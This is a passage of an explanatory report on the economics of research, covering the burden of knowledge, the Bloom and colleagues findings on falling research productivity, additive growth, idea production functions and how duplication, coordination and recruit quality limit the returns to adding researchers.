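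Whether an employer needs more people depends on why teams have grown. If teams are large because no one person knows enough, a team that lacks a skill needs someone who has it. If they are large because researchers share equipment, a new hire may be of little use without more machine time. If author lists have grown only because customs have changed, there may be no need for more people. The increase in what researchers must learn may account for about a quarter of the growth in team size in the subfields of mathematics where Soviet researchers were strong, but no comparable test gives a figure for laboratory science or engineering. Long author lists in a field are therefore poor evidence that projects there need large teams.

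### Can the burden become lighter?

Some critics doubt that the burden must keep growing. Gilliam, in the newsletter FreakTakes, calls the hypothesis "flimsy" from a historical perspective. *against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, argues that new theories often make old learning unnecessary. Ptolemy's astronomy explained the motion of the planets with a system of circles upon circles. Once astronomers had accepted that the planets go round the sun, they could improve the theory by replacing circular orbits with ellipses, without knowing Ptolemy's system.

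Jones accepts that a scientific revolution can reduce how much researchers must learn, and he finds one clear case in his data. In physics, the ages at which future laureates received their doctorates and made their discoveries fell in the early twentieth century, reached their lowest point in the late 1920s, when physicists had just established quantum mechanics, and have risen since. The old theory had failed, so a young physicist could reach the frontier without mastering all of it. The Kellogg School of Management (2011), in an article on later research into laureates' ages, adds that physics papers of that time mostly cited recent work. Jones found no such fall in the other fields he studied, and he concludes that revolutions of this kind are rare.

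Textbooks lighten the burden even without a revolution. A student can learn in an afternoon a result that took its discoverers years, and she may never read the original papers. D therefore depends on what a newcomer still has to learn, which can grow much more slowly than the literature. Software and instruments also help when people can use them without understanding how they work. But training became longer over the twentieth century, which suggests that these aids did not keep pace with new knowledge. Part of the increase may have been time spent waiting for posts and grants.

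Generative AI might do more than earlier tools, because it can answer questions about a subject the researcher has never studied. In Jones's model, a reliable assistant of this kind would work like a colleague from another field, letting one person cover more topics without more training. Papers would then need fewer specialists. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* says that generative AI changes how researchers cope with the burden, but career records will take years to show whether researchers have become broader as a result.

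### Young fields and how they age

In a young field, there is little existing knowledge to learn. A newcomer can reach the frontier quickly, and one person can master several topics, so the model predicts young contributors and small teams. Experienced people should have little advantage, as in the physics of the 1920s. A project may still need many people to build software or run experiments, but it shouldn't need many just to cover the necessary knowledge.

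If researchers need larger teams because there is more to learn, then as the field ages, newcomers should take longer to make their first notable contribution, move between topics less often and work with more specialists from other parts of the field. Longer training combined with narrower expertise would be the clearest sign, because either alone could have another cause. Larger teams alone could be due to shared equipment or changes in who gets credit.

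Age can also overstate how much researchers have to learn. The average age of contributors can rise simply because the people who joined in an early boom have grown older, which is why Jones compared discoverers' ages with the age of the population. A young field may also attract people in their thirties who trained in something else, and they would be old at their first contribution even if they had needed only six months to learn the new subject. The time between entering the field and the first notable contribution is a better measure. References can understate how much newcomers have to learn, because a fast-growing field will cite mostly recent papers however much that is.

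A fast-moving field may reward specialists while it is still young. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the same release of Soviet mathematics to compare specialists with generalists. Specialists gained in subfields where knowledge was changing fast, and generalists gained in slower ones. Researchers in a young, fast-moving field may have little to learn before they reach the frontier, but those who try to follow every topic could soon fall behind in all of them.

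## Does each researcher produce less progress than before?

If researchers must learn more before they can add anything new, the same number of them should achieve less as a field advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on each. It found that progress per researcher had fallen in almost every case, usually by between 3% and 10% a year. The paper measured this fall but treated the burden of knowledge as only one possible cause. Its co-author is Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge.

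### The growth identity

The calculation starts from a simple equation:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The equation is always true because it only rearranges the definition of research productivity. The economists tested whether research productivity stays constant, as many models of economic growth assume. If it does, 1,000 researchers who raise a crop's yield by 2% this year can keep raising it by 2% a year indefinitely, and permanently doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate.

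The records usually give spending on research, not the number of researchers, and some of the money goes on equipment. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and call the result the effective number of researchers. If a company spends $10 million when that average is $50,000, it has 200 effective researchers. If it spends $40 million a generation later, when the average has reached $100,000, it has 400, so its research effort has doubled while its spending has quadrupled.

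If spending were adjusted for consumer prices instead of earnings, a laboratory with the same staff would seem to use more and more resources, and its productivity would seem to fall, because pay rises faster than prices as a country gets richer. Dividing by earnings also gives less weight to less able recruits, as long as employers pay them less. The researchers got similar results when they used national income per person instead of graduates' earnings.

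### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This is a growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors.

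The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing 35% a year, so each researcher produced one eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, chip density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

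The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. It ranges from eightfold, when Bloom and colleagues counted each firm's spending only in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, to 26-fold on a broader count. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel was tiny in 1971, with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The main risk is that the early records miss some firms, which would make the rise in research effort look too steep. To reduce it, Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild.

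The blog Nintil repeated the calculation with different firms, because Intel dominates the recent spending figures and some companies in the data don't make leading-edge chips. Its author counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chip-making equipment. Their effective research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, faster than in the original study, although TSMC was a young company at the start. Nintil also found that Intel's rival AMD improved its processors far more per dollar than Intel did. Part of the industry's decline in research productivity may therefore come from Intel becoming less efficient, but the decline remained with every choice of firms the author tried.

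### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

The table gives Bloom and colleagues' main results for other parts of the economy. "Years to halve" is how long research productivity takes to fall by half at its average rate of decline.

| Case | Period | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10 |
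| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | −7.3% | 9 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6-fold | −6.1% | 11 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 11-fold | −3.4% | 21 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number approved in the US | 9-fold | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | −7.2% | 10 |
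| Listed companies | 1980s–2000s | Growth in sales | 4-fold | −11.1% | 6 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 23-fold | −5.3% | 13 |

**Crops.** Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year. The figures in the table count only research on better seeds. When the researchers also counted work on pesticides and other crop protection, research effort rose less and research productivity fell more slowly, by 6.2% a year for corn and 3.3% for wheat. Cotton, where research productivity rose by 1.3% a year, was the one exception among their crop results.

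**Medicine.** The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. For individual diseases, the researchers estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided them by the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. Cancer research productivity fell by 5.1% a year when effort was measured by trials, but by only 0.6% when it was measured by all publications. Productivity also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

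Bloom and colleagues measured a company's progress by the growth of its sales, stock-market value, workforce or sales per worker. Measured by sales, research productivity fell in 78% of the firms they could follow for two decades and 88% of those they could follow for three. This is their weakest evidence, because sales can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to research. Firms also tend to grow more slowly as they become large and old, which would lower growth per researcher even if new ideas were no harder to find.

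For the whole economy, progress is measured by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital cannot account for. Since the 1930s this growth has slowed somewhat while research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research effort is measured broadly, from spending that includes software, music, books and films.

The researchers needed evidence at both levels because each counts against a different objection. The economy-wide figures count against the idea that chips and corn get harder to improve but people keep inventing new kinds of product, so research as a whole is as productive as ever. The chip and crop figures count against the idea that researchers are spread over more products and remain just as productive on each one.

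Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the company analysis in Germany and China to test whether the American decline was only a return to normal after exceptional post-war growth. In Germany, research productivity fell by an average of 5.2% a year between the 1990s and the 2010s, close to the figure for the whole US economy. In China, it fell by 23.8% a year between the 2000s and the 2010s, when companies were expanding research by more than 20% a year from a low base. Within the 2010s alone, it fell by 7.3% a year.

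The German result makes it unlikely that the pattern is unique to the United States. It doesn't test the method, though, because Boeing and Hünermund used the same definitions.

### Should progress be counted in percentages?

Bloom and colleagues define progress as a growth rate, so a technology that improves by the same amount every year counts as slowing down. If a field adds ten units a year, that is a 10% gain when the total is 100 but only a 1% gain when it is 1,000. With a constant staff, measured research productivity would fall by 90% even though the staff produced the same amount each year. A commentator for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why economists should take this measure as the benchmark.

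"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises productivity or income by a certain percentage, not by a certain number of dollars. Most theories of growth use this definition, and the paper was testing those theories. It adds that patent records for most of the twentieth century fit the definition, because a roughly steady flow of patents accompanied steady percentage growth. But it describes the definition as a convenience and suggests that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

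*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds evidence that total factor productivity in the United States has risen by a constant amount each year since the Second World War, rather than by a constant percentage. If its level in 1947 is 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of about 2.5% at first, but only about 1.2% after 40 years, when the level had doubled. Measured by the amount added each year, productivity growth has not slowed.

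Philippon tested the two descriptions by fitting each to the data up to 1983 and using it to forecast 1984 to 2019. The straight line came much closer than the exponential curve, which predicted an acceleration that never happened. Over 129 years and 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, reached the same conclusion for the United States, even when its statistical method started from the assumption that constant gains were unlikely. But Philippon also found that the gains became larger around 1930, and that growth in Britain increased in the late seventeenth century and again around 1830.

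Measuring progress in absolute rather than percentage terms changes some results greatly and others only a little. The absolute gain per researcher equals the percentage gain per researcher multiplied by the technology's level. The fall in research productivity in absolute terms is therefore the fall in percentage terms divided by the growth in the level, with both expressed as multiples.

| Case | Fall in percentage gain per researcher | Growth in the level | Change in absolute gain per researcher |
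|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | About 3 million-fold | Rose more than 100,000-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 52-fold | About twofold | Fell about 26-fold |
| Whole US economy, 1960s–2000s | 8-fold | About 1.7-fold | Fell nearly fivefold |

These are rough conversions, and the last row combines the fall that Bloom and colleagues found with the level from Philippon's straight line. On these figures, the objection is strongest for chips, where progress per researcher has either fallen or risen sharply, depending on the measure. For corn and the economy as a whole, each researcher adds less than before on either measure. This is true even though Philippon found that yearly gains have stayed the same, because many more researchers now produce them.

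The medical results avoid the problem because Bloom and colleagues counted drugs approved and years of life saved in absolute terms. They did so because life expectancy in the United States has risen by a steady 1.8 years a decade rather than by a steady percentage. Research productivity fell in medicine too, apart from the weak result for cancer publications.

The better measure depends on what the progress is for. Patients benefit from each extra year of life, whatever the average already is. A transistor added to a modern chip with billions of them is worth far less than one added to a chip from 1971, so percentage growth is the more sensible measure for chips.

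### Do inventions still come but bring less growth?

Growth in sales or total factor productivity is also an indirect measure of what research produces. Companies have to turn an idea into a product and sell it, and competition, regulation and recessions affect the result. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore asked separately whether research spending still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They measured ideas by patents, which they linked to US Census Bureau records of almost all American private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

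Patents per dollar of research spending, after inflation, rose over the period. The researchers also found a rise when they counted only citations from other firms, or only "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Adjusting for prices instead of wages should make a rise harder to find, because wages grew faster, so this difference in method doesn't explain why the result looks so unlike that of Bloom and colleagues.

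The economists also estimated how a firm's patents rise with its research spending. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending was associated with 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s with 4.8% more. These are only associations, since firms may spend more when they already have promising ideas, but the increase is the opposite of what "ideas are getting harder to find" would suggest.

Inventions also continued to help the companies that made them. Ten percentage points more growth in a firm's stock of patents was associated with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker over five years in the late 1970s, and 3.7 points more in 2012–2017. But the growth common to all the firms fell, after allowing for their patents, size and age. Over four decades, the firms' own patents accounted for about a quarter of the growth in their sales. In the 2010s, patents still contributed to growth while other influences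 reduced it.

The two studies differ partly because they look at different companies. Bloom and colleagues used firms listed on the stock market, and among those firms Fort and colleagues also found that patents per research dollar had fallen. But listed firms' share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period, as software and service companies took over from manufacturers, so a study confined to listed firms misses a growing share of invention.

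The studies also define an idea differently. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a patent that brings half as much growth counts as half an idea, while Fort and colleagues count it as a whole one. Patent counts also leave out inventions that firms keep secret or cannot protect, which might include the ideas that matter most for growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if patents had become less important or less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened, and it did not.

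More patents each year do not necessarily mean faster growth. Fort and colleagues point out that they estimate the number of new patents, not the growth rate of the stock. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's inventions, perhaps because the largest companies are better at keeping rivals out. If so, each researcher contributes less to the economy as a whole than before, even though the number of inventions per researcher has not fallen.

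The sources include no direct reply by Bloom and colleagues to these findings. In their 2017 paper, they had already acknowledged part of the argument, that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. The objection also applies less to their chip and seed results, because transistor counts and crop yields do not depend on how well a company sells its products.

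The two explanations call for different remedies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the research organisation where Goldschlag works, explains that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding more or better researchers is the obvious way to raise growth. If the problem lies in turning inventions into growth, extra researchers would produce more inventions without removing that obstacle. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell, not harder to find.

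### How progress can stay steady

Because a technology's growth rate equals research effort times research productivity, it stays constant whenever effort rises as fast as productivity falls, as happened with chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant.

They describe how research gets harder with the equation

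growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of the technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. When A rises by 1%, research productivity falls by about β%. If β is 0, research never gets harder.

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives an estimate of β. The estimate is 0.2 for chips (7% divided by 35%), 3.4 for the whole economy and 7.2 for corn seed. Doubling the density of chips therefore makes each researcher about 13% less productive, while doubling the economy's total factor productivity makes each about 90% less productive. Each doubling of chip density makes the next only slightly harder, but density doubles five times in ten years, so research productivity halves over that period. The annual rate of decline is therefore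 a poor measure of how far a field has exhausted its opportunities.

The equation also implies that if research effort stopped growing, progress would continue but slow down. Over ten years, annual growth in chip density would fall from 35% to about 21% with β at 0.2, and annual growth in total factor productivity would fall from 1.5% to about 1% with β at 3.4. If β were exactly 1, a fixed number of researchers would add a constant amount each year. Philippon's straight line therefore implies a β above 1 for the US economy, because the number of researchers grew while the yearly gains did not.

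These projections assume that β is a fixed property of a field. Fort and colleagues object that the equation can match any data if economists choose a new β for each industry and period, so a good fit is not evidence that accumulated knowledge causes the decline. The early improvement in cancer research also doesn't fit a constant β.

The fall in progress per researcher does not necessarily mean that research has deteriorated. The blog Nintil points out that the trends in the whole-economy data look fairly regular since the 1930s, with no date at which science obviously went wrong. It quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that people should expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs rather than treat it as a puzzle. The online essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* adds that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over most of history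 this has outpaced the growing difficulty.

### When a lower yield is a reason to hire

Research productivity measures how much growth each researcher produces, but an employer also needs to know what that growth is worth. Suppose ten researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and each improvement raises sales by the same percentage. With sales of $10 million, the team adds $1 million a year, or $100,000 per researcher. Later, the same 10% takes 40 researchers, but sales have grown to $100 million. The team now adds $10 million a year, or $250,000 per researcher. Each researcher produces a quarter as much improvement as before but adds two and a half times as much in sales, so the company has good reason to employ 40 researchers or more.

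Bloom and colleagues argue that chip research grew because computing is useful in so many industries that demand for better chips rose fast enough to justify the falling yield per researcher. The growth in research effort is also part of the reason research productivity fell so quickly. A manager who looked only at the yield per researcher would have cut the staff of one of the most valuable research programmes in the economy.

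The argument works only if the value of progress rises enough to offset the fall in progress per researcher. If sales in the example had stayed at $10 million, each of the 40 researchers would have added $25,000, and the company would probably have done better to accept slower improvement. Employers also need to know what the next recruit would add, which crowding may make quite different from the average contribution of current researchers.

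A country cannot double its research workforce every 13 years indefinitely, because it eventually runs out of people to recruit. A company can grow much faster by hiring from its competitors, but then the field's total research effort stays the same. The company may advance faster without speeding up the field, unless the recruits are more productive in their new jobs.

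## How much more is produced when more researchers are added at once?

An employer can't infer from falling research productivity how much the next recruit would add, because productivity may fall for different reasons. Earlier researchers may have already made the easier discoveries, which slows everyone down equally. Crowding may also reduce what each researcher achieves. When more people work at the same time, they may repeat one another's work or spend longer keeping each other informed, and the larger group may include more people with less talent for research.

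### The idea production function

Economists usually describe both effects with a single equation, the idea production function:

new knowledge = θ × S^λ × A^φ

The left-hand side is the amount by which knowledge, or a technology, improves in a year. The symbols on the right are:

- S is research effort, the number of researchers at work that year.
- λ (lambda) is the returns to parallel research. If it is 1, output rises in proportion to S, and if it is below 1, output rises by less.
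- A is the level that knowledge or the technology has already reached.
- φ (phi) shows how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Above 0, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and below 0 they make them harder.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

Dividing both sides by A turns the yearly improvement into a growth rate, θ × S^λ × A^(φ−1). The equation in the previous section is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 1 − φ. Growth can slow down even when earlier discoveries help later research. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A with S unchanged doubles the yearly improvement but halves the growth rate.

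The table shows what happens in the first year after a field doubles its staff, before the extra discoveries change A.

| λ | Output after doubling the staff | Output per researcher | Increase in staff needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 100% of before | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 84% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 71% | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 59% | 16 times |

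If λ is 0.5, expanding a field from 50 to 100 researchers adds only 41% as much output as the first 50 produce on their own. In this equation, each additional researcher adds λ times the current average output per researcher.

The effect of φ takes longer to appear. Suppose a field with λ of 0.5 and φ of −1 has steadily growing research effort and permanently doubles its staff. Yearly progress jumps by 41%. The extra discoveries make later ones harder, so the jump fades, and knowledge ends up about 19% higher than it would otherwise have been.

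### Estimates of λ

λ and φ are hard to estimate separately from records of growth and research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when a technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, dividing the technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives only the ratio λ / (1 − φ). In Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio is about 0.27.

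Very different pairs of values fit that ratio. If λ is 1, φ is about −2.7, and each discovery makes the next much harder. If λ is 0.5, φ is about −0.8. If λ is 0.25, φ is about 0.1, so discoveries make later ones slightly easier, and progress per researcher falls mainly because of crowding. How much harder ideas have become to find therefore depends on λ, which can't be determined from the growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to study whether AI could speed up its own development, and the ratio doesn't separate the two exponents there either.

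Erdil and his co-authors used fluctuations in the American data to try to estimate λ separately. Their estimate was 1.33, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about 0.8. It is imprecise because productivity and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ as three unrelated ones would. If λ is above zero, the ratio is easier to estimate, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

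The researchers could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers added nothing. They conclude that the American data give only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, affects productivity growth. The evidence is weak because two smooth upward curves are compatible with almost any λ, so the result does not show that hiring researchers is useless.

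Other studies have estimated λ using various methods and often patent data, and most find a value well below 1. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, which means that doubling research effort raises output by about 15%. They also found some sign that journals favour certain results. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from studies published between 1984 and 2006. These range from 0.10 to 0.56, so doubling research effort would raise output by 7% to 47%. The patent estimates by Fort and colleagues in the previous section correspond to a λ of roughly 0.26 to 0.48.

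Several of these figures may be too low for predicting the effect of hiring more researchers. Many studies measure research effort by spending, and when companies spend more, part of the money raises salaries without adding people. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured effort by labour. Errors in measuring effort also tend to push estimates of λ towards zero. But companies may spend more when they already have a promising idea, which would make the estimates too high.

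The value also depends on what else grows with the staff. Doubling the number of biologists adds less output if they have to share the same microscopes. Erdil and colleagues warn that a study can go wrong if it leaves out equipment or the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure the effect directly by randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, although this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

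An estimate for a whole economy may not apply to one company either. Separate companies may duplicate each other's research, which one company can avoid among its own teams, while a single project may suffer delays that hardly matter to a whole industry. So although the published figures make a λ below 1 likely, they can't show whether a lab that doubled its staff would get 15% or 80% more done. The causes of crowding are a better guide, because an employer can check which of them apply.

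### Duplicated work

Researchers who don't know about each other's projects may spend a year on the same experiment. Suppose a problem has five possible approaches, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. A single team has a 20% chance of choosing the right one. If four teams choose at random, the chance that at least one is right is 59%, and with eight teams it is 83%. Doubling the number of teams from four to eight therefore multiplies the chance of success by 1.41, which is what a λ of 0.5 would give.

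The loss depends on how the teams choose their approaches. If a manager gave each team a different approach, four teams would have an 80% chance of success and five would be certain to succeed. If all four chose the same fashionable approach, they would do no better than one team. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) describes cases in basic research where only one approach is right, so if one project succeeds, the others fail. It compares the best mix of projects with the mix that competing research units would choose.

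Nobody knows how common duplication is. Historians can count "multiples", cases in which several people independently made the same discovery. The 1987 article points out that this count understates duplicated effort, though not necessarily by much. For example, a team that gives up when a rival publishes first leaves no second discovery to count.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) compared parallel with sequential research by groups of AI agents that run machine-learning experiments and write papers other groups can read. One group, or "laboratory", working alone produced 40 papers in 50.6 hours for $92. Three working at once took an average of 54.6 hours to produce 40 papers each and cost $280 in total. The parallel laboratories reached higher accuracy sooner but used computing power less efficiently. One reason given is that they may test similar ideas before they can see one another's results.

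Some duplication is worthwhile. Other researchers have more reason to trust a result that a second team has reached independently, and several simultaneous attempts may produce an answer months earlier than attempts made one after another. An employer can reduce unhelpful duplication by sharing early results and dividing up the approaches, but it has much less control over what rival companies duplicate.

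### Coordination and Brooks's law

People who share a task also have to tell each other what they are doing. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, 10 form 45 and 20 form 190.

If every pair in a group of n researchers needs to talk for an hour a week, each member loses n − 1 hours of a 40-hour week.

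| People | Pairs | Hours left for research each week | Compared with a group half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 180 | |
| 10 | 45 | 310 | 1.72 times |
| 20 | 190 | 420 | 1.35 times |
| 40 | 780 | 40 | 0.10 times |

Output in this example peaks at about 20 people, and each additional person then reduces it. A constant λ can't describe this pattern, because any λ above zero implies that adding people always increases output. The idea production function summarizes a large field reasonably well, but it may describe a single project team poorly.

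Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, their colleagues have to stop work to teach them, and everyone then has more people to keep informed. Brooks also pointed out that some tasks can't be divided at all.

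Brooks's law applies to projects that are short of time. Suppose five programmers each complete one unit of work a week, and their manager adds five newcomers. For the first four weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time, so the group completes 10 units instead of 20. After that, ignoring time spent on communication, it works twice as fast as before. A project with four weeks left would now take five, one with six weeks left would still take six, and one with ten weeks left would take only eight. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

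Counting every pair also overstates the time a large organisation loses to coordination, because most pairs don't need to talk. If 20 people split into four teams of five, and only the four leaders talk to one another across teams, the pairs in regular contact fall from 190 to 46. In the example above, the group would have 708 hours a week for research instead of 420. A lab can therefore grow without much extra coordination if its projects are separate, for example if each team tests a different model or studies a different kind of failure. It is much harder to add people to a single piece of work in which everyone's part depends on everyone else's.

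Separate teams talk less, though, so they may duplicate each other's work. The four teams in the example save 288 hours a week, but a single duplicated project could easily waste more time than that. The right amount of contact between teams depends on how likely they are to choose the same problem.

### Less able recruits

Employers usually try to hire the best people they can find, so a field that grows quickly may have to accept weaker candidates. Output then rises proportionally less than headcount, even if nobody duplicates work or spends more time coordinating. If ten researchers produce one unit each and ten recruits produce 0.6 each, doubling the staff raises output from 10 to 16. A study that measured headcount without adjusting for researcher quality would estimate λ at about 0.68.

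Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated how much this has mattered in the United States, where the share of the workforce employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. According to their model, the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. The paper's most recent abstract, which uses data up to 2021, also reports a fall of half. According to the same abstract, research productivity fell only half as much as earlier studies reported once researchers' ability is taken into account.

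Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from earnings because nobody measured it directly in 1960. They assumed that people who left research for other jobs were close to the borderline between the two careers. These people earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that borderline researchers are less able than average ones. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal as the profession grew, which is consistent with it taking in people with a wider range of ability.

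The main cause was the expansion of higher education, which brought less able people into the pool employers recruit from. But researchers became a smaller share of graduates over the period, which slightly raised their average ability, because the graduates who chose research tended to be the ones who were good at it.

Other evidence points in the same direction. In an appendix from July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare the aptitude test scores of Americans in two long-running surveys of young people, one begun in 1979 and the other in 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later survey, but other workers' scores did not change in this way. Ekerdt and Wu also cite research from Denmark, where the average IQ of doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002.

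Patents show a similar decline. The appendix compares inventors by the decade of their first patent. It uses only patents from each inventor's first ten years and counts the citations each patent received in the ten years after it was granted. With controls for year, technology and number of co-inventors, inventors who started in the 2010s collected about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have gained less from experience, for example because they had more to learn, as the burden of knowledge would predict.

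The 49% figure is less certain than this agreement suggests, though the evidence for some decline is stronger. The figure is based on the assumption that pay reflects research ability, but salaries also depend on demand for particular skills and on location. The direct comparison of leavers with stayers starts only in the 1990s, so the estimates for earlier decades depend more on the model's assumptions about how ability is distributed.

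Selection differs from the other causes because it stops when the research workforce stops growing as a share of all workers. Ekerdt and Wu therefore treat it as temporary and keep it separate from λ. In their equation, S is the researchers' total ability, not their number. Economists who only count researchers attribute the whole decline to discoveries getting harder, and so underestimate growth. Ekerdt and Wu's correction multiplies the long-run growth rate predicted by standard models by 1.85.

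Their average for the whole country is a poor guide to any one employer. A company with ten good applicants for every post may be able to double its staff without hiring less able people, while one that has already hired most of the specialists in a small field may not. Managers can check this by comparing the people they hired last year with those they hired three years before, or by looking at how good their rejected candidates were.

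### Output in research groups of different sizes

Studies of research groups measure the combined effect of these causes. Cook and colleagues surveyed 398 heads of UK biology laboratories and fitted an equation of the form S^λ to the number of papers each group had published over five years. The exponent was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.06, so a group twice as large published about 1.5 times as many papers. The exponent was almost the same, 0.56, when they counted only papers on which the head was first or last author.

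Papers from larger groups were only slightly more influential. The exponent was 0.10 for the average impact factor of the journals (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) and 0.12 for average citations per paper per year, so doubling a group's size went with about 9% more citations per paper each year. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers and only about 2% of the variation in impact factor, so a funder could predict little about a group's performance from its size.

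An exponent of 0.57 seems to suggest that each new member adds less than the one before. To check, Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same data:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (number of members other than the head)

The straight line fitted about as well as more complicated curves. The table shows what it implies for groups of different sizes.

| People in the group, including the head | Papers in five years | Papers per person | Papers added by one more member |
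|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Papers per person fall from 6.0 to 2.3 as groups grow, but the twentieth member adds as many papers as the third. The average falls because each group has one head, who accounts for about ten papers, and a larger group spreads those ten over more people. The figures show no sign that large groups waste their members' time.

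If a group of 20 grew to 40, the equation with the exponent of 0.57 would predict 1.5 times as many papers, and the straight line would predict 1.8 times as many. The largest group in the survey had 31 people, so neither forecast has much support.

Even if each member adds the same amount, creating new groups may be a better use of money than enlarging existing ones. On these figures, a new head adds about ten papers and a new member about two, so new heads produce more papers per pound unless a member costs less than a fifth as much. Cook and colleagues thought that large a cost difference unlikely in the UK and recommended funding more heads. They also expected that appointing more heads would lower their average quality, which is the selection problem again. Each postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers over five years, compared with about 1.5 for each doctoral student.

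These estimates describe existing groups, and heads with better ideas or reputations probably attract more staff, so part of the 1.9 papers per member may be due to the head. The survey also covers only heads who replied (398 of the 2,849 contacted) and had stayed at one institution for five years.

If the straight line holds, comparing professors by their number of papers can be misleading. Suppose one professor's group has ten people and another's has five, including the professors. The first group would publish about 27 papers in five years and the second about 18, even if the two professors were equally productive and so were their staff. A university could therefore lengthen its professors' publication lists by paying for more doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, without hiring better people.

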